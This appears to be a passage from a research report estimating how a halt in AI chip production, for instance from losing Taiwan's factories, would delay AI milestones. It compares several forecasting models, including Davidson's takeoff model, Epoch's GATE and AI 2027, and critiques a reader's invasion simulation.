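| 3 years | 5.5 months | 11 months | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| 5 years | 5.5 months | 11.5 months | 0 months | 1 month |

If chips and algorithms both return fully to their earlier trends, algorithms take longer to get there, because later research only gradually makes up for what the missed experiments would have taught.

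### Faster algorithms and larger shares

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are well above the baseline. If algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, and chips contribute about a third of that growth. During a lasting halt that doesn't affect algorithms, a milestone that would take one year on trend would take 1.6 years, compared with 1.9 in the baseline, and one that would take two years on trend would take 3.1. A one-year halt would delay milestones by four months, compared with five and a half in the baseline.

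Faster progress is less reassuring if research depends on compute, and the time to the first milestone then depends on why progress is faster. If ideas are easier to find than the baseline assumes (a lower β), the milestone takes 2.6 years. If ideas are as hard to find as in the baseline but researchers gain more from each additional chip (a higher λ), it takes 4.1 years, slightly longer than at the baseline.

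A developer could also take chips from others. Suppose a leading developer doubled its share of the world's chips at the start of a lasting halt. If the halt didn't affect algorithms, the developer would reach the first milestone after 15 months instead of 23, and the second after 3.2 years instead of 3.8. Both would arrive eight months sooner, because the developer's share doubles only once.

Doubling a developer's share of chips helps it far more if research depends on compute. The developer has twice as many chips for its models, and its research also runs about 1.5 times as fast. It reaches the first milestone after 1.2 years instead of 3.9, and the second after seven years instead of never. But other developers lose the chips it gains, so they fall further behind. Judging by their shares of running capacity at the end of 2025, some of the leaders may already be too large to double their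 share more than once or twice.

A halt would also slow the leading developers more than the world as a whole. Their computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so a year of progress at their previous pace requires 12 times as much effective compute, compared with 7.5 times for the world. In a lasting halt, that 12-fold increase would take 2.4 years without any reallocation of compute, or 1.7 years if the developer doubled its share.

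### How forecasting models treat a halt

#### Time-horizon forecasts

The model by Whitfill and colleagues is the easiest to apply to a halt. Their website converts any future path of computing power into a forecast of time horizons, so a user could enter a path that stays flat for a year and then starts growing again.

The forecast would be wrong during the halt, because the rule of proportional growth does not hold when computing power stops growing. In OpenAI's data, the time horizon and computing power grew at nearly the same rate. If the number of working chips fell by 5% a year, the rule would therefore imply that the time horizon also falls by about 5% a year, even though developers would keep the models they had already trained.

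Users can also enter spending in dollars, but the website then assumes that the amount of computation each dollar buys keeps growing at the 2018–2025 rate. This would hide the effect of a halt, because more spending can't buy chips that aren't being made. The model is more useful for a partial halt that lowers growth for many years, because the adjustment period it leaves out matters less.

#### Davidson's takeoff model

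Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates how quickly AI might go from automating a small part of human work to automating nearly all of it. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it is built around three production functions, which calculate the output of ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. The summary from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Davidson worked, breaks down the effective compute in the largest training run as

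effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the three terms. The equation works well while buyers can get the chips they pay for, but it has no separate term for installed chips or chips that break.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can change the model's parameters. To imitate a full halt, users would need to make the product of the equation's last two terms fall by 5% a year. Stopping only chip improvement would not be enough, because rising spending would still buy more computation in the model. In a real halt, rising spending would mostly raise the price of existing chips.

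Hardware research needs care as well, because new chip designs could not add any computing power until production resumed.

#### Epoch AI's GATE

*GATE* treats the stock of chips explicitly. Purchases add to it, and a constant share disappears each year. The model also separates the effects of better software, which makes the whole stock more useful, from those of better hardware, which affects only newly bought chips. If purchases fall to zero, its equation for effective compute reduces to

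growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software − loss rate of chips

This structure is right for studying a halt, but the default loss rate of 30% a year is probably far too high. New purchases partly hide the error in normal times, but during a halt it can determine the result.

By default, software efficiency starts out doubling every year (a continuous growth rate of 70%). Together with 2.5-fold growth in chips, this makes one trend-year equal to a 5-fold increase in effective compute. Software growth slows as improvements become harder to find and software approaches an assumed limit. If research budgets stay flat during a halt, effective compute only about doubles before it falls when the loss rate is 30%. With a 5% loss rate, it reaches the 5-fold increase in about four years.

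*GATE* could also understate the effect of a halt, because its software research depends on money rather than chips. In the model, a company that keeps the same research budget loses no software progress when the stock of chips for its experiments shrinks. However, doubling the budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%, so shifting money from chips to research would not bring a rapid recovery.

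*GATE* also differs in adding up the computation spent on training over time, so models can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips as developers continue to train them. Under this accounting, a lasting halt would delay the first milestone by five months rather than eleven, at the baseline values and with a constant share of the chips used for training. This is probably too optimistic for developers who start each new model from scratch, but it fits those who keep training an existing one.

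Users can approximate a halt in *GATE* with a very high tax on hardware, and they can also limit the size of training runs. A surprise halt is harder to represent because the standard version calculates the best plan for a decision-maker who knows the future and would therefore buy chips early. *GATE* leaves explicit limits on chip-making capacity to future work.

A rushed recovery is expensive in the model. A full return to trend after a one-year halt would require the stock to grow 4.75-fold in a year. Under the model's default formula, each unit of computing capacity would then cost about 2.3 times as much as in a year when the stock grows 2.5-fold. This supports the earlier judgement that the figures in the two right-hand columns for a one-year halt are too optimistic.

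#### AI Futures and AI 2027

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach advanced capabilities. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, uses a compute forecast in which the leading company's computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year. The world's supply grows 2.25-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from the company's rising share.

A user can represent a halt by changing that path, but a forecast based on the original path includes no halt. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the project's overall forecasts don't mention a possible war over Taiwan. In the original scenario, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade, but only in response to the American lead in computing power. A war that started for other reasons would also halt chip production.

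The essay cites Manifold, a prediction market, which put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the first figure was slightly too high. Neither figure counts a blockade without a full invasion. Even if the true chances are half as large, a forecast that ignores a possible invasion will underestimate the chance that AI milestones arrive late.

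### A simulation of losing Taiwan

In 2025, a reader of *AI 2027* wrote a short program to estimate how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the scenario's race between an American company and a Chinese one. The simulation starts in May 2025, when the American company has about nine times as much computing power as the Chinese company. The American company's computing power then grows 3.4-fold a year, and the Chinese company's 5-fold.

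The program then makes four changes. China merges its AI companies after a year, which multiplies the leading company's computing power by 2.5. Taiwan's factories are lost after either 10 or 18 months, and deliveries of new chips to the American company fall to one eighteenth. The American government gives the company its rivals' chips, which also multiplies its computing power by 2.5. China steals the American company's best AI model in the twentieth month.

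One version assumes that progress depends on how many calculations a company has performed in total. In this version, if Taiwan is lost after 18 months, the companies reach 3 × 10²⁹ calculations at nearly the same time, about 41 months after the start. The program's author concluded that the United States could easily lose its lead if Taiwan were lost, and that any further economic trouble might make this certain.

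Running the program with one change at a time leads to a different conclusion. The American company reaches the same total after 39 months without a war or an American merger, and after 58 months with the war but no merger. The war therefore adds 19 months, and the merger removes 17 of them. A merger of that size is possible in theory, since the five leading American developers together used 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But the government would have to take most of the rivals' chips and put them to use immediately.

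The near tie also depends on an inconsistency. The author wrote that an invasion would leave both countries with only domestic chips, but the program cuts only American deliveries, so the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing 5-fold a year. If the Chinese company's deliveries also fall to one eighteenth, it reaches the total about 17 months after the American company.

That cut may be too severe for China, which makes some of its own chips. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that domestic chips provided about a third of Chinese companies' computing power. If deliveries fell to a third of their old rate, the Chinese company would finish about five months behind. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that China would win, though it correctly shows that the outcome depends on how many chips each country can still make.

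In the program, installed chips keep running after the invasion, which is realistic. The program leaves out chip failures, but a failure rate of 5% a year would change the results much less than the assumptions about mergers and China do.

A second version assumes that progress depends on the square root of computing power, so a company with four times as many chips advances only twice as fast. Without a merger, an American system that would otherwise have been ready a year after the loss of Taiwan arrives eight months late in the first version and three and a half months late in the second. The square root is based on *AI 2027*'s estimate that algorithms and computing power have each contributed about half of past progress. The baseline values here imply nearly the same split, with algorithms contributing 55%.

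### Halts that begin close to a milestone

A halt would delay a milestone only slightly if developers were close to reaching it, because most of the growth they needed would already have happened. If a lasting halt began three months before developers expected to reach a milestone, they would reach it about three months late, or four if research depended on compute. If the halt began two years before, the delay would be 22 months even if the halt didn't slow progress in algorithms.

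A milestone only a few months away might not be delayed. The number of running chips would probably keep growing for two to seven months after an abrupt loss of Taiwan's chip production, as companies installed chips they had already received. The developer may also have started training the model that would reach the milestone, in which case it needs its existing chips to keep working more than it needs new ones. A war that cut off electricity to data centres would threaten such a model more than the loss of the chip factories would.

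If algorithms are unaffected and shipments resume where they stopped, a one-year halt delays any milestone at least six months away by about five and a half months. If research depends on compute, the delay rises from seven and a half months for a milestone six months away to nearly a year for one five years away. If shipments fully catch up after the halt, more distant milestones are delayed less because there is more time to recover. A government could not delay a particular milestone by a year with a halt that began a few months beforehand, unless it also restricted the chips already in use.

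The delay also depends on the kind of milestone. AI able to do all AI research might set off the software intelligence explosion described earlier. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated a 65% chance of such an explosion with a fixed amount of hardware, which is close to the situation in a full halt. His best guess was that the systems' useful output would then rise about 300-fold before progress began to slow.

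Davidson's estimate starts with ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed for a given score fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year. He calculated that each doubling of cumulative research effort produced 2.9 doublings of efficiency. This number, called *r*, must be above 1 for progress to speed up.

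Davidson then lowered *r* to 2.2 because research on ImageNet had probably grown faster than the field as a whole, to 1.7 because some gains could happen only once, and to 1.1 to allow for software getting closer to its limits. He gave a 50% chance that efficiency improvements alone would be enough. He raised this to 85% when he included improvements that made the systems more capable, then lowered it to 65% to account for possible bottlenecks, including the fixed supply of computing power.

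With an *r* of 1.1, progress would speed up only gradually. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% less time than the one before. With an *r* of 0.9, each would take about 8% longer. The difference between these cases would be small over a halt of a year or two. How quickly the AI researchers achieved their first doubling would matter more.

A halt also weakens one of Davidson's arguments for a high *r*. Critics could object that progress on ImageNet was so fast because a sudden increase in computing power had made new, easily improved methods practical. Davidson replied that the first AI systems able to do all research would probably also use far more computation than earlier ones, so they should have many easy improvements left. That would still be true if the halt began just after developers had built such systems with a large new supply of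 chips. But if the halt began several years before the systems were built, researchers would already have found the easy improvements using the same chips.
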